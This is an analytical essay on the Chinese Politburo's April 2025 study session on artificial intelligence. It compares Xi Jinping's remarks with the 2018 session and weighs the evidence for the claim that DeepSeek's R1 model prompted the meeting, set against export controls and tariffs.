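# Xi Jinping's April 2025 Politburo study session on AI and its link to DeepSeek

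## From China's first AI plan to the DeepSeek months, 2017 to April 2025

On 25 April 2025 China's Politburo held a study session on artificial intelligence. The Politburo is a group of about two dozen senior Chinese Communist Party leaders, headed by Xi Jinping as general secretary. At its regular study sessions (集体学习), members hear an expert lecture on one subject and a closing speech by Xi. Zheng Nanning, an engineer at Xi'an Jiaotong University, gave the lecture on AI. CSIS, a Washington think tank, counts the session as the twentieth held by the Politburo that took office in October 2022. It was the second session that any Politburo had held on AI, after one in October 2018. Xinhua, the state news agency, published the official summary, or readout, on 26 April.

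Three months before the session, DeepSeek, a small company in Hangzhou, had released its R1 model, which came close to the best American models on sale. Many observers saw the session as Beijing's response. To judge that claim, readers need to know how study sessions come about and how much AI policy Beijing already had before its leaders noticed DeepSeek.

### How a study session works

Hu Jintao, Xi's predecessor, started the Politburo's collective study sessions in December 2002. By mid-2021 the Politburo had held 151 of them, about eight a year (Hart 2021, *The CCP's Shifting Priorities*). Most took place on the same day as its ordinary monthly meeting. A standard session lasts about two hours, with 80 minutes of lecture, 30 of questions and discussion, and 10 for the general secretary's closing remarks (Gore 2020, *The Chinese Communist Party Politburo Collective Study Sessions*). Xi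 has cut the usual number of lecturers from two to one and has officials lecture more often than Hu did.

A Politburo member can propose a study session topic from his own policy area, or the Party's General Office, its commissions and other policy bodies can submit one. The Central Policy Research Office then manages the selection. Hart and Gore both believe the general secretary has the final say, though neither can document it. Hart adds that Xi chairs many of the commissions that submit proposals. It is safe to assume that Xi wanted a session on AI, but it is not public who first suggested it or when.

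Preparing a lecture takes months. A ministry assembles a research team, or sometimes several competing ones, to write the text, and the two Party offices vet it. Officials then sit through two or three full rehearsals and correct the speaker's volume and pace, according to Lu's *The Collective Study Sessions of the Politburo* (2007). Lu writes that preparation usually takes three months. A professor who lectured on historical materialism in 2013 reported needing slightly longer, according to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy. Lecturers from the Hu years said they had three to six months, according to *Where 'top student' has a new meaning* (Wu, Jiang and Li, 2011).

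Tanaka (2007) also gives about three months as normal in *党中央政治局集団学習会の内幕*, a Japanese digest of a Chinese magazine's interviews with Party staff. But he notes that the Party sometimes sets a topic at short notice, which matters for any claim about what triggered a session. His best example is the session of 28 April 2003, on science and technology and the fight against SARS. He suspects that the organisers had planned a lecture on science and added the epidemic as it worsened, which would explain why that session alone had three lecturers.

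The study sessions do more than inform the leaders. Zhou Dadi, who lectured on energy in 2005, told Wu and colleagues that Hu wanted "to form some common ground among top leaders", whether or not policy changed. According to Lu, General Office staff told Chinese reporters that the sessions did more to get existing decisions carried out than to improve new ones. The sessions also signal to officials across the country what the leadership cares about, a purpose that the Center for Strategic Translation, which translates and annotates Party documents, ranks above educating the Politburo. Ministries draw on what the general secretary says at the sessions. For example, blockchain guidelines that two agencies issued in June 2021 cited a speech Xi gave at an October 2019 session. Gore is more critical of the sessions under Xi and sees more signalling and political theatre in them than learning.

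A session usually sets out existing policy. The October 2018 session on AI, for example, came more than a year after the government's national AI plan, as the introduction to DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) of the readout points out, and the lecturer, Gao Wen, sat on the committee that advised on carrying out that plan. Occasionally a session comes before something new. In July 2023 the Politburo studied the governance of military affairs, and by the end of December nine generals had lost their positions. ChinaTalk uses this as its example of a session that signalled action to come, though the order of events is the only evidence, and a purge of that size was probably already under way.

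Accounts of any study session are also limited because Xinhua reports only the topic, the lecturer and selected remarks by the general secretary, not the discussion. The full text of a speech sometimes appears much later. Xi's speech to a November 2015 session on Marxist political economy, for example, came out in August 2020.

### AI policy before DeepSeek

In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which aimed to make China a world leader in AI by 2030. The plan created few new funding mechanisms. It directed existing government venture funds toward AI and set provinces competing to build research parks and attract companies, according to a 2025 history of Chinese AI policy by the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. Private investment followed, and Chinese start-ups took 48% of the world's equity funding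 for AI in 2017, up from 11% the year before. China's leaders then saw AI mainly as a set of separate tools, such as face recognition, speech recognition and factory automation, and Chinese companies became world leaders in several of those fields.

OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 showed that American companies were well ahead in language models, a branch of AI to which Beijing had paid little attention. China's economy grew by only about 3% that year. Regulators still reacted first by trying to control the technology. In April 2023 the internet regulator drafted rules that would have required developers to guarantee the truth and accuracy of all their training data, which no developer could do. Scholars and companies objected, and the final rules of July 2023 were much softer.

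The second setback came on 7 October 2022, when the United States barred the sale to China of the most advanced AI chips and the tools for making them. These export controls hurt less at first than Beijing had feared, because Chinese companies had stockpiled chips and Nvidia, the leading American designer, brought out slower versions that stayed within the limits, including the H800. The United States extended the controls to cover those versions in October 2023, and Nvidia responded with an even weaker chip, the H20.

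The Carnegie Endowment interprets these years as a cycle in which Beijing loosens control when it feels behind in technology and tightens it when it feels strong. That fits 2017 to 2024 fairly well. But Carnegie acknowledges that the cycle gives no clear prediction for April 2025. By then China's AI companies looked strong while its economy looked weak, whereas the two had previously moved together.

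The Party had also put its concern about AI's dangers in writing before DeepSeek became famous. In July 2024 the Third Plenum, a meeting of the Party's Central Committee that sets economic direction for about five years, called on the country to "establish an AI safety supervision and regulation system". The same resolution, quoted in Guo's (2025) article for the state broadcaster CGTN, *Who are the tech giants attending symposium with President Xi?*, listed AI among the strategic industries due for better policy support. Little visible work on the safety system followed that year, but any call for AI oversight in Xi's later speeches would follow one the Party had already adopted.

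### DeepSeek-V3 and R1

Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in 2023 with money from High-Flyer, his hedge fund. On 26 December 2024 the company released DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose language model, with a technical report that gave an unusually exact account of its cost. Training took about 2.79 million chip-hours on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips, which came to $5.58 million at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. That figure covers only the final training run and leaves out salaries, earlier research, failed experiments and the price of the chips, so comparisons with the whole budget of an American lab were wrong. The run was still cheap compared with Meta's training of its largest Llama 3.1 model, which took about 31 million hours on a faster chip. Much of the saving came from a design that uses only 37 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, on a given piece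 of text.

R1 followed on 20 January 2025. It was V3 with further training by reinforcement learning. The model attempted problems in mathematics and programming whose answers a computer could check, and received a reward for correct answers. Over many rounds it learned to write out long chains of reasoning before answering. OpenAI had introduced this kind of "reasoning model" with o1 only four months before. DeepSeek (2025) announced performance "on par with OpenAI-o1", and R1's scores on two mathematics tests, both within a point of o1's, support that claim. *DeepSeek releases R1, R1-Zero, and six smaller distilled models* reported at the time that R1 solved 79.8% of the problems from AIME 2024, a hard American school competition, and 97.3% of a broader set called MATH-500.

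R1's terms of release were also new. OpenAI sold access to o1 but kept the model private. DeepSeek published R1's weights, the files needed to run or alter a model, under a licence that allows free commercial use. It also released six smaller models trained on R1's outputs, and sold access to R1 at about a twenty-seventh of OpenAI's price for generated text. A year later, Hugging Face's *One Year Since the "DeepSeek Moment"* traced much of the progress of Chinese open models in 2025 to this release.

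Investors took a week to react. On Monday 27 January Nvidia's shares fell 17% and the company lost almost $600 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss of any company up to then. Investors feared that good models might need far fewer expensive chips than everyone had assumed. The effect in China was the opposite. The Hang Seng Tech Index, which tracks Chinese technology companies, was up 28% for the year by 18 February, according to *Not just Alibaba's Jack Ma* (Gordon, 2025) in Fortune magazine.

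### How Beijing took up the company

On 20 January, the day DeepSeek released R1, Liang attended a meeting where Premier Li Qiang, the head of government, gathered opinions on the draft of his annual Government Work Report. The invitation must have gone out before the release, so officials were already interested in DeepSeek before the panic on Wall Street, presumably because of V3 or the company's earlier models.

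Four weeks later, on 17 February, Liang was one of dozens of entrepreneurs at a symposium that Xi held for the heads of private companies. Six of them spoke, including the founders of Huawei, Xiaomi and the robot maker Unitree, but Liang did not. Analysts whom Gordon cites saw the meeting as a symbolic end to the crackdown on technology companies that had begun in 2020, and an economist at the bank Macquarie attributed Beijing's friendlier tone to the coming trade war with the United States.

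The rush to use DeepSeek's models is better evidence of the company's effect. Within weeks the carmaker BYD was building R1 into its products, and Baidu and Tencent were offering DeepSeek's models alongside their own. State-owned companies and local governments also adopted them. Doctors consulted the models on treatment plans, and officials used them in searches for missing people. The Carnegie Endowment attributes this partly to political incentives, because provincial leaders wanted to attract investment and look competent, much as they had after the 2017 plan. Private investors were more cautious, and venture funding for Chinese AI start-ups fell by nearly half in the first quarter of 2025 from a year earlier.

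Official favour also brought supervision. According to press reports collected by the Carnegie Endowment, the authorities in Zhejiang, DeepSeek's home province, began to screen investors before they could meet the company's management, and told headhunters not to approach its staff. Some employees reportedly handed in their passports because they had access to information that might count as state secrets. The authorities also advised leading AI researchers at other companies not to travel to the United States. Neither DeepSeek nor the government has confirmed these measures, but they are what one would expect if Beijing had come to see the company as a national asset.

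On 5 March 2025 Li Qiang delivered the Government Work Report to the national legislature, promising to push forward AI+, the government's programme for spreading AI through the economy and public services, and to support the wide use of large models. Li had announced AI+ in his March 2024 report, nine months before DeepSeek released V3, so the aim of putting AI to practical use predated that model. DeepSeek gave the programme a cheap model that any city or factory could run, and probably a good deal of momentum.

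### Chips and tariffs in April 2025

By the time the Politburo met in late April, a new US restriction on chip sales had become more urgent technology news than DeepSeek. On 9 April the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell its H20 chip to China, which in practice stopped the sales. Nvidia made this public on 15 April and expected to lose up to $5.5 billion on inventory and orders. The H20 was slow at training new models but good at running finished ones, and the rush to adopt DeepSeek had raised Chinese demand for chips that could run models. Chinese leaders therefore had a new reason to worry about chips, partly connected to DeepSeek's success.

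The tariff war was even larger. President Trump imposed a 10% tariff on all Chinese goods in February and another 10% in March. On 2 April, which he called "Liberation Day", he announced a further 34%. China retaliated, and each side raised its rates several times within days. By 11 April the American tariff on most Chinese goods stood at 145% and the Chinese tariff on American goods at 125%, levels at which trade between the two countries could not last long.

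The Politburo dealt with the consequences at its regular meeting on 25 April, the day of the AI session. The meeting was about the economy, according to Takshashila Institution's *High Politics in China* (2026), and the Politburo told officials to prepare fully for the worst case, speed up government borrowing and support companies and jobs.

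## What Xi said on 25 April 2025, compared with 2018

Xinhua's readout of the session is about a thousand Chinese characters long. Two short paragraphs give the topic and the lecturer, and six summarise Xi's closing speech. Most of his instructions begin with 要 ("must") and have no subject. English translators add "we", but it is rarely clear which ministry or level of government he meant, and he gave no budgets or deadlines.

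No fuller text of the speech seems to have come out since, although Qiushi, the Party's theory journal, printed Xi's speech on culture to the 17th study session within six months. In July 2026, Xinhua reviewed Xi's statements on AI and quoted the 2025 speech only in the readout's wording. The lecture also remains unpublished.

Many English-speaking analysts worked from *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. It lacks one important sentence about China's weaknesses. CSIS's *At the 20th collective study session of the CCP Politburo, Xi Jinping* and Sinocism, a newsletter on Chinese politics, both print the complete Chinese text beside an English translation. DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Calls for ‘Healthy Development’ of AI* (2018) is a full translation of Xinhua's readout of the 31 October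 2018 session. That readout is much longer than the 2025 one, so a subject's absence in 2025 may only mean that Xinhua had less space.

### The topic and the lecturer

In 2018 the Politburo studied the "current status and trends" of AI development. Its topic in 2025 was "strengthening the development and supervision" of AI, so regulation was already on the agenda before Xi gave his closing remarks.

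Zheng Nanning, the lecturer, works on computer vision and pattern recognition, the branches of AI that let machines interpret images and other signals. He earned his doctorate at Keio University in Japan in the early 1980s. In 1986 he and his former supervisor, Xuan Guorong, founded an institute for AI and robotics at Xi'an Jiaotong University. Geopolitechs' *China Sets Ambitious Agenda for AI in High-Level CPC Politburo Study* describes the institute as the first in China devoted to AI research. Zheng later became the university's president and started a national contest for self-driving cars. Recently he has worked on robots and "embodied intelligence", or AI that acts in the physical world.

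Helen Toner of CSET took the choice of Zheng as a sign that language models and similar developments did not especially interest the Politburo. In DigiChina's *Xi’s Message to the Politburo on AI*, a collection of specialists' comments from the week after the session, she called him an "old-school machine learning researcher" from outside the areas that were booming. ChinaTalk sees his work as a close match for the Politburo's interests, because computer vision underpins the state's surveillance systems and Beijing hopes that robots will modernise Chinese industry. Zheng had also argued since 2016 for pursuing basic research and practical applications together, which is more or less what Xi went on to demand.

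Zheng has called AI a double-edged sword and asked for help from law and philosophy in handling its risks. ChinaTalk likens him and Gao Wen, the 2018 lecturer, to Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two founders of modern AI who warn about its dangers. The comparison is a stretch, because Zheng's known remarks on risk are quite general and the evidence for Gao is a paper on the security risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI) that he co-wrote in 2021, three years after his lecture.

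### Self-reliance and chips

The 2018 headline could have applied to almost any policy: strengthen leadership, plan well, clarify tasks, lay a solid foundation. The 2025 headline was more specific. It called for self-reliance (自立自强) and application orientation (应用导向), which means giving priority to the use of AI in industry, science and services. The opening paragraph added that China should make full use of its "new-type national system" (新型举国体制).

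This last term does not occur in the 2018 readout, and its English translations differ. Xinhua's *Xi urges promoting healthy and orderly development of AI* (2025) gives the official version, "the new system for mobilizing the resources nationwide". Others write "whole-of-nation system", which can sound as if the state meant to do everything itself. Kristy Loke, an independent researcher who wrote for DigiChina's collection, explains it as a division of labour in which the government organises and supplies resources but accepts that the market is better at producing breakthroughs. Xi put companies in charge of innovation a few paragraphs later in the speech, which supports her reading.

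In Sinocism's translation, Xi then said that China's overall strength in AI had made a "systematic leap" but that shortcomings remained "in areas such as fundamental theories and key core technologies". CSET's version lacks this sentence. Without it, Xi's next demand, to face the gaps squarely, comes straight after his praise and makes little sense. The sentence also appears in the Chinese text on a Zhejiang provincial government website, so CSET's translator probably skipped it by accident. In 2018 Xi had also told officials to attend to China's shortcomings, but he had not claimed that a leap had already taken place.

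Much of the passage on research repeats the earlier speech. Both times, Xi asked for breakthroughs in theories, methods and tools, and wanted core technologies in Chinese hands. He left "core technologies" undefined in 2018, but in 2025 he named high-end chips and foundational software and told the country to concentrate its efforts on them. Foundational software usually means operating systems and the programming tools on which other software depends. The aim was a base of hardware and software that is "independent and controllable" (自主可控) and works as one system. DigiChina's editor, Graham Webster, explains the Chinese phrase as freedom from foreign dependencies or interference that could cause trouble. Compatibility matters because a Chinese chip is of limited use to developers whose programs run only on Nvidia's software.

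The most likely reason for the sharper wording is the American export controls imposed between the two sessions. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society, also writing for DigiChina, calls the passage a direct response to American policy and to the leadership's fear of falling behind. Sinocism read it as bad news for Nvidia and good news for Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, and concluded that the two countries would now build separate AI systems however much Washington relaxed its controls. That conclusion goes further than the text, in which Xi set a goal for domestic technology but did not tell anyone to stop buying American chips. The goal also predates the controls, as the 2018 speech shows.

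The research passage ends with a new call to use AI to change how science is done and speed up discoveries in every field. Johanna Costigan of the Paulson Institute notes in the same collection that the phrase "paradigm shift" was already spreading through the Party press. A *People's Daily* article in mid-March had applied it to both AI models and the upgrading of old industries.

### Companies, data and public money

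In 2018 Xi named two Chinese advantages in AI, the amount of data and the size of the market. By 2025 he had added a complete industrial system and a wide range of situations in which to apply AI. Both additions fit the new emphasis on application. Xi had already called for research guided by problems and demand in 2018, but ChinaTalk notes that this idea now appeared in the headline and seemed to be more about spreading existing technology than inventing new technology. Loke traces this priority to the "Four Orientations", principles from 2020 in which Xi called for science to serve economic needs, among other things.

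Xi called for companies to lead the work, together with universities, research institutes and users of the technology. His report to the Party Congress in October 2022 had already called for companies to lead joint research with universities and institutes. Geopolitechs argues that China had traditionally relied on state universities and institutes, and that the top leadership had never before explicitly endorsed company-led innovation, but given the 2022 report, this second claim could be true only of AI. The 2018 speech was weaker on this point, describing a path "guided by demand and driven by the market". In 2025 Xi also asked for coordinated construction of computing infrastructure and more open sharing of data. He did not mention open-source models.

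The paragraph on policy support is the most practical part of the speech. In 2018 Xi told officials to increase their support. In 2025 he listed the means: intellectual property rules, government spending and taxes, public procurement, access to research facilities, and finance for technology companies. Procurement could matter a good deal for domestic chips, because the state can buy from a supplier before its product is competitive, although Xi did not make that connection. The 2018 speech also covered training specialists, which Xi extended in 2025 to AI lessons at every stage of schooling and general AI education for the public. He also asked for better career support and fairer ways to assess researchers' work.

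The 2025 readout omits several subjects that Xi covered in 2018. He spoke at length then about using AI to improve people's lives, and listed education, medicine, sport, housing, transport, care for elderly and disabled people, and domestic service. He also wanted AI in government decision-making, smart cities, environmental protection and public security. Of these subjects, only education remains in the 2025 readout, as a way to train people for AI. The readout also omits the 2018 instruction to officials at all levels to study the technology themselves.

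The applications that remained were in science and industry, where AI could raise productivity and make China less dependent on other countries. This shows what Xi, or at least Xinhua's editors, considered most important. It doesn't mean Beijing had lost interest in the omitted uses. The AI+ programme covered public services, and police use of face recognition needed little encouragement from the Politburo by 2025.

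### The paragraph on risk

In 2018, Xi's remarks on risk took up two sentences near the end of a long passage on public services and policing. He called for the analysis and prevention of "potential risks", research on legal and ethical problems, and corresponding laws. In 2025, risk had its own paragraph. Xi said AI brought unprecedented opportunities and "unprecedented risks and challenges". To keep AI "safe, reliable and controllable", he told officials to speed up work on laws, regulations, application standards and ethical guidelines, and to build systems for technology monitoring, early warning and emergency response.

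The closing formula is identical in the Chinese of both years. DigiChina's 2018 translation has "secure" where CSET's has "safety", but the Chinese word, 安全, covers both, so Xi did not move from national security to AI safety. English translations also use "unprecedented" for two different Chinese terms. Xi described the opportunities with the ordinary term, 前所未有, and the risks with 前所未遇, literally "never before encountered", which arguably stresses their unfamiliarity more than their size.

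Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment and two researchers at Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, interpreted the paragraph differently in DigiChina's collection. Singer called it Xi's "most direct acknowledgment of AI safety concerns to date". He took the concrete instructions as a sign of "imminent regulatory action", and thought that China's AI safety movement was gaining influence, though it was still a minority in policy circles. He also thought the speech lent credibility to the China AI Safety and Development Association, a new body that presents itself as China's counterpart to other governments' AI safety institutes.

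The Concordia researchers, Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou, agree that no Chinese leader had previously called AI's risks unprecedented, and that documents of this kind normally give safety a sentence or two rather than a whole paragraph. But they conclude that Xi "amplifies rather than redirects" existing policy. The demand for controllable AI dates from 2018, and the Third Plenum called for a system of safety supervision in July 2024. Even the most novel phrase, on monitoring, warning and response, has precedents in ethics guidelines from 2021 and in the February 2025 revision of the National Emergency Response Plan. They also doubt that Xi's call for speed would change much, because the agencies that write technical standards already had detailed work plans.

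Singer is right about Xi's words, as far as the public record shows, but Wagner and Zhou have the better case on policy because they can point to an earlier source for nearly every element. ChinaTalk offers Singer some support, finding the language similar to that of papers the new association had handed out at the Paris AI summit in February. Those papers proposed early-warning thresholds for AI that might cause a catastrophe. The similarity is weak evidence, because monitoring risks, issuing alerts and responding according to a prepared plan is the standard sequence in emergency management.

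The paragraph also does not specify which risks Xi meant. Wagner and Zhou note that he described no scenario and named no technology. Chinese regulation at the time dealt mainly with political content, privacy and bias, while some security experts and standards bodies had begun to discuss threats to human survival. Wagner and Zhou consider it plausible but unconfirmed that the Politburo discussed such extreme risks.

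Later statements do not settle what Xi had in mind in 2025. At a Shanghai conference in July 2026, he spoke of the need for timely measures to prevent loss of control, according to China News Service, which is more specific than anything in the 2025 readout. Two days later, a commentator for Qiushi's website explained Xi's renewed call for safe, reliable and controllable AI and listed the dangers as biased algorithms, filter bubbles and the misuse of data. Xi's phrase is broad enough to cover both these dangers and loss of control.

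### AI as an "international public good"

The last paragraph of the 2025 readout, on international cooperation, has no counterpart in 2018. Xi wanted China to help countries of the Global South build their technical abilities and to narrow the worldwide gap in access to AI. He also wanted governments to align their strategies, rules and technical standards, and to agree soon on a global framework for governing AI. He had already raised the subject outside the study sessions. According to Xinhua's review, he wrote to a Shanghai AI conference in September 2018, a month before the 2018 session, that countries needed to cooperate on the legal, security, employment and ethical problems of AI.

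Sinocism called the paragraph a "smart response" to the AI Diffusion rule, a US plan to sort the world's countries into three tiers and limit how much AI computing power the lower ones could obtain. A Chinese offer of help would appeal to governments in the lower tiers. Toner connected the paragraph with America's retreat from international leadership.

The main dispute is over Xi's statement that AI can be an "international public good" (国际公共产品). In economics, a public good is something that everyone can benefit from without using it up, such as clean air. Singer quoted the phrase as "global public good" and traced it to the Venice Statement of 2024, in which Chinese and Western scientists called for cooperation against the dangers of advanced AI. If he is right, an idea from the international AI safety community had reached Xi. One possible route is Xue Lan, a Tsinghua University professor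 who has lectured to the Politburo three times. He was lead author of a report that described AI safety as a global public good, and he was in the group behind the Venice Statement.

ChinaTalk considers such an influence plausible but raises two objections. First, Xue and his colleagues meant that *safety* is a public good, because a country that prevents an AI disaster protects everyone, while Xi applied the term to AI itself, in a passage about spreading the technology. Second, ChinaTalk says Xi used the word "international", not "global", and blames Xinhua's English report for the confusion. An international good passes between states, and a state can choose its partners, so on a cynical reading Xi was offering good terms to countries that work with China.

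The objection about safety is the stronger one. Xi probably chose "international" because Chinese diplomats had used the whole phrase "international public goods" for years. He had applied it to the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of infrastructure projects abroad, in his report to the 2022 Party Congress, so he did not need to get it from the Venice Statement. Party media have since used the term in the older sense. In a July 2026 commentary, Xinhua called China a "provider" of international public goods in AI and gave Chinese training plans and cooperation initiatives as examples.

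### Technologies that Xi did not name

The 2025 readout contains very little about the technology itself. Toner found no mention of generative AI, large language models, reasoning models, agents or AGI. Xi referred only to the rapid progress of "new-generation" AI. The style of Party documents is unlikely to explain this, because the 2018 readout was more technical. In it Xi mentioned deep learning, the method behind most modern AI, as well as human-machine cooperation and autonomous systems. Toner suggests that the leaders did not want to focus on the newer developments, at least in public, and adds that China's many rules on generative AI prove that they knew about them.

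The absence of DeepSeek's name means less, since neither readout names any company.

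## How analysts and state media linked the session to DeepSeek

People who call the session a response to DeepSeek may mean that DeepSeek prompted the Politburo to hold it, that DeepSeek changed Xi's message, or that the message was a turn towards frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the time. Each claim needs its own evidence, because one can be true while the others are false. For example, the Politburo could have chosen the topic because of DeepSeek, and Xi could still have repeated his 2018 policy. Several analysts who seemed to disagree in 2025 were addressing different claims.

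### DeepSeek as the reason for the session

Three days after the session, the consultancy Trivium China wrote that DeepSeek's success had "propelled AI to the top of China's tech policy agenda". In *Politburo holds a second AI study session after seven years* (2025), it also noted that no other subject in science and technology had received two sessions. Trivium expected a wave of central and local government support, much of it wasted because local officials would back local companies regardless of their prospects. It offered no evidence about who had chosen the topic or why.

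An anonymous ChinaTalk author called DeepSeek the "obvious answer" to why the Politburo was studying AI now, but said the session might also have served to explain several new funding programmes. The author doubted that policy had changed much, since study sessions are usually "moments of crystallization".

Scott Singer made a similar but distinct argument in DigiChina's collection, writing that the session "reinforces" a post-DeepSeek strategy of faster adoption at home and technological self-sufficiency. This implies that the strategy already existed, and Singer did not say what had caused the meeting. Both parts of the strategy also predate DeepSeek's fame, as Xi's 2018 speech and the AI+ programme show.

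### What the dates can show

ChinaTalk supports its answer by reasoning that if the organisers started work in January 2025, a few months of preparation would bring them to April. The dates are consistent with this answer, but also with other explanations.

| Event | Date | Days before the session |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek releases V3 | 26 December 2024 | 120 |
| US publishes the AI Diffusion rule | 13 January 2025 | 102 |
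| DeepSeek releases R1 | 20 January | 95 |
| Trump announces the Stargate data-centre project | 21 January | 94 |
| Nvidia's shares fall 17% | 27 January | 88 |
| Xi's symposium with entrepreneurs | 17 February | 67 |
| "Liberation Day" tariffs | 2 April | 23 |
| US tells Nvidia it needs a licence for the H20 | 9 April | 16 |

Preparation for a study session usually takes about three months, which puts the start of this one at around 25 January. That was five days after R1 came out, two days before the panic on Wall Street, and just before a week-long public holiday in China. Officials could have reacted to R1 that quickly, but the schedule would have been tight. If they were reacting to V3, they had almost a month more. But if preparation took four months, it began the day before V3 came out, and some lecturers from the Hu years remembered needing as many as six. The Party can also shorten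 the process, as it seems to have done during the SARS epidemic in 2003, and it could have added DeepSeek to a lecture on AI that was already being prepared.

The timing is consistent with DeepSeek having prompted the session, but does not prove that it did. The AI Diffusion rule came out a week before R1, and Stargate, a plan by OpenAI and its partners to spend up to $500 billion on American data centres, came a day after. Either could also have persuaded Xi to hold a Politburo study session on AI. The date the Party approved the topic would help to decide among the three, but it is not public.

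The new tariffs and the H20 restriction in April came too late to prompt a session with anything like normal preparation. They could still have affected what Xi said, since a closing speech is easier to revise than a lecture.

ChinaTalk also noted that the session came about two and a half years after ChatGPT's release, and that the 2018 session came a similar time after AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, beat the Korean champion Lee Sedol. It dates that match to November 2016, but AlphaGo won in March 2016. The correct date strengthens the comparison, since it makes the gaps roughly 29 months for ChatGPT and 31 for AlphaGo, whereas the November date would put the AlphaGo gap at less than two years. If the Politburo does take about two and a half years to respond to a breakthrough, the session was a response to ChatGPT rather than DeepSeek. But two cases are too few to establish a pattern,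 and ChinaTalk itself allowed for coincidence.

### Whether DeepSeek changed the message

Kristy Loke argued that DeepSeek's success "has not led to a strategic adjustment" in Beijing, citing Xi's renewed commitment to the new-type national system. She pointed out that Beijing had made a similar choice after ChatGPT, when it reformed markets and research and widened access to data and computing power instead of putting its main resources behind a few selected companies. DeepSeek's success as a private company gave the leadership little reason to regret that choice.

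Helen Toner also stressed continuity, finding the readout remarkably consistent with earlier Party messages despite changes in the technology. She also cited the choice of lecturer, Zheng Nanning, who worked in a different field from DeepSeek. This is some evidence against DeepSeek being the reason for the session, because a Politburo curious about R1 could have invited a specialist in language models. But ChinaTalk argues that the Party picks lecturers to present what Xi already wants to hear. Zheng, an eminent engineer with long experience of official committees, would suit that purpose whatever had prompted the meeting.

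Kevin Neville, who contributed to the same collection, took a middle position. He wrote that Xi's speech repeated the goals of the 2017 plan but with "sharpened urgency", which he attributed to chip controls and other outside pressures.

In July 2025, Singer and Matt Sheehan made the fullest case that DeepSeek did change something, in a history of Chinese AI policy for the Carnegie Endowment. They argue that R1 restored the leadership's confidence by seeming to close most of the gap that ChatGPT had opened. The argument is part of their theory that Beijing alternates between tightening and loosening control.

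Singer and Sheehan divide the period since 2017 into four eras. The "Go-Go Era" of the first national plan lasted until early 2020. In the "Crackdown Era" that followed, with the economy growing by 8.4% in 2021, Beijing felt secure enough to fine the internet company Alibaba $2.8 billion and regulate recommendation algorithms. ChatGPT and a weak economy then led to the "Catch-Up Era", in which the economic planning agency gained influence over AI rules while the internet regulator lost it. The present "Crossroads Era" began with DeepSeek, which renewed confidence that might have led to another crackdown if the economy had been stronger.

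Singer and Sheehan's theory has two weaknesses as an explanation of the April speech. First, their early signs of tighter control include rules on labelling AI-generated content, adopted in March 2025, and a planned system of digital identities, but regulators had published drafts of both in 2024, before R1. The supervision of DeepSeek's staff and investors is better evidence, though it concerns one company. Second, Singer and Sheehan cite official promises of better AI laws as one sign of the new confidence, and their source for those promises is the readout of the April session. The theory can help explain the session, but it would be circular to then use the session as independent proof of DeepSeek's effect.

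The readout contains one likely sign of DeepSeek's influence, Xi's new claim of a "systematic leap" in Chinese AI. That claim would have been harder to make in 2023, when Chinese companies were struggling to match ChatGPT. However, Xi credited the Party's planning and then turned immediately to China's shortcomings. If DeepSeek changed his message, it probably did so here, by letting him describe China as a strong competitor with specific weaknesses.

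### American pressure

Paul Triolo considered the timing important because the session came soon after the "DeepSeek effect" had swept China's AI sector, but he attributed Xi's tone to fear of the United States. In his account, Chinese leaders increasingly believed that Washington meant to reach AGI first and use it to gain a decisive advantage over China.

Bill Bishop, who writes Sinocism, did not mention DeepSeek in his comments on the session. He noted that Xi wanted AI to spread much faster through the economy, and otherwise wrote about American restrictions, covering Nvidia, Huawei and the AI Diffusion rule.

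The Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research organisation, also left DeepSeek out of its first analysis. *Stabilization and 'Struggle'* presents the session as part of Beijing's response to tariffs and decoupling. The Politburo had spoken of an "international economic and trade struggle" at its economic meeting earlier that day, and in Jamestown's view, Xi then applied the same thinking to technology. That week, a vice-minister of commerce called for "extreme thinking" about how bad the trade conflict could become.

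This was certainly the mood in Beijing, but the link to the AI session is weak. The session's readout does not mention tariffs, the United States or "struggle". The Politburo usually holds two such meetings on the same day, so the shared date means little.

Export controls are a better explanation, because they had been in force since 2022. MERICS, a Berlin institute that studies China, makes this case in *China's drive toward self-reliance in artificial intelligence*. It cites the April session as an example of Beijing's drive for AI sovereignty, which it calls a fairly recent turn that followed American restrictions. The aim is older than that, since MERICS itself traces the state's main chip fund to 2014, but the controls made Beijing pursue it much harder. In 2024 Beijing announced a third round of the fund worth 340 billion yuan, more than double the first.

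MERICS also reports that the state supports chips most heavily and gives developers of language models less direct help. DeepSeek emerged from a protected home market and the worldwide open-source community. By early 2025, Chinese models were close to the best American ones, but Chinese chips lagged further behind. Nvidia had sold more than a million H20 chips in China in 2024, compared with about 200,000 AI chips from Huawei, and DeepSeek had judged Huawei's most advanced chip inadequate for training.

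MERICS doesn't use these figures to explain why the Politburo met, but they suggest how DeepSeek and American pressure could together have led to the session. Once DeepSeek had shown that Chinese companies could build competitive models, chip supply stood out as the main obstacle. A leader impressed by R1 might then talk about chips and hardly mention models, which is roughly what Xi did.

### State media and Reuters

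The Xinhua readout does not name DeepSeek, so any official link must come from other coverage. In *Xi urges sound AI advancement* (2025), published on 28 April, Cao Desheng of the state-run China Daily wrote that Xi's remarks came amid uncertainties caused by American "tariff and trade wars". Two paragraphs later, he described DeepSeek as a start-up that had surprised the world with cheap open models. He did not say that DeepSeek had led to the session, and he ended with the 2017 plan and an Azerbaijani commentator's praise for China's long-term planning.

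A day later the state broadcaster CGTN advertised a talk show, *How China's tech breakthroughs reshape global competition* (2025). The announcement mentioned the Politburo session, which made the programme timely, and promised a discussion of "breakthroughs like DeepSeek AI and humanoid robotics". CGTN did not claim a causal link between the two either. Both outlets publish in English for foreigners, to whom DeepSeek was probably the only familiar name in Chinese AI.

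A Reuters report carried by the Pakistani newspaper Business Recorder used DeepSeek in much the same way, as background to a story about Xi's call for self-reliance. It said the company's January model had challenged the assumption that American sanctions were holding back Chinese AI.

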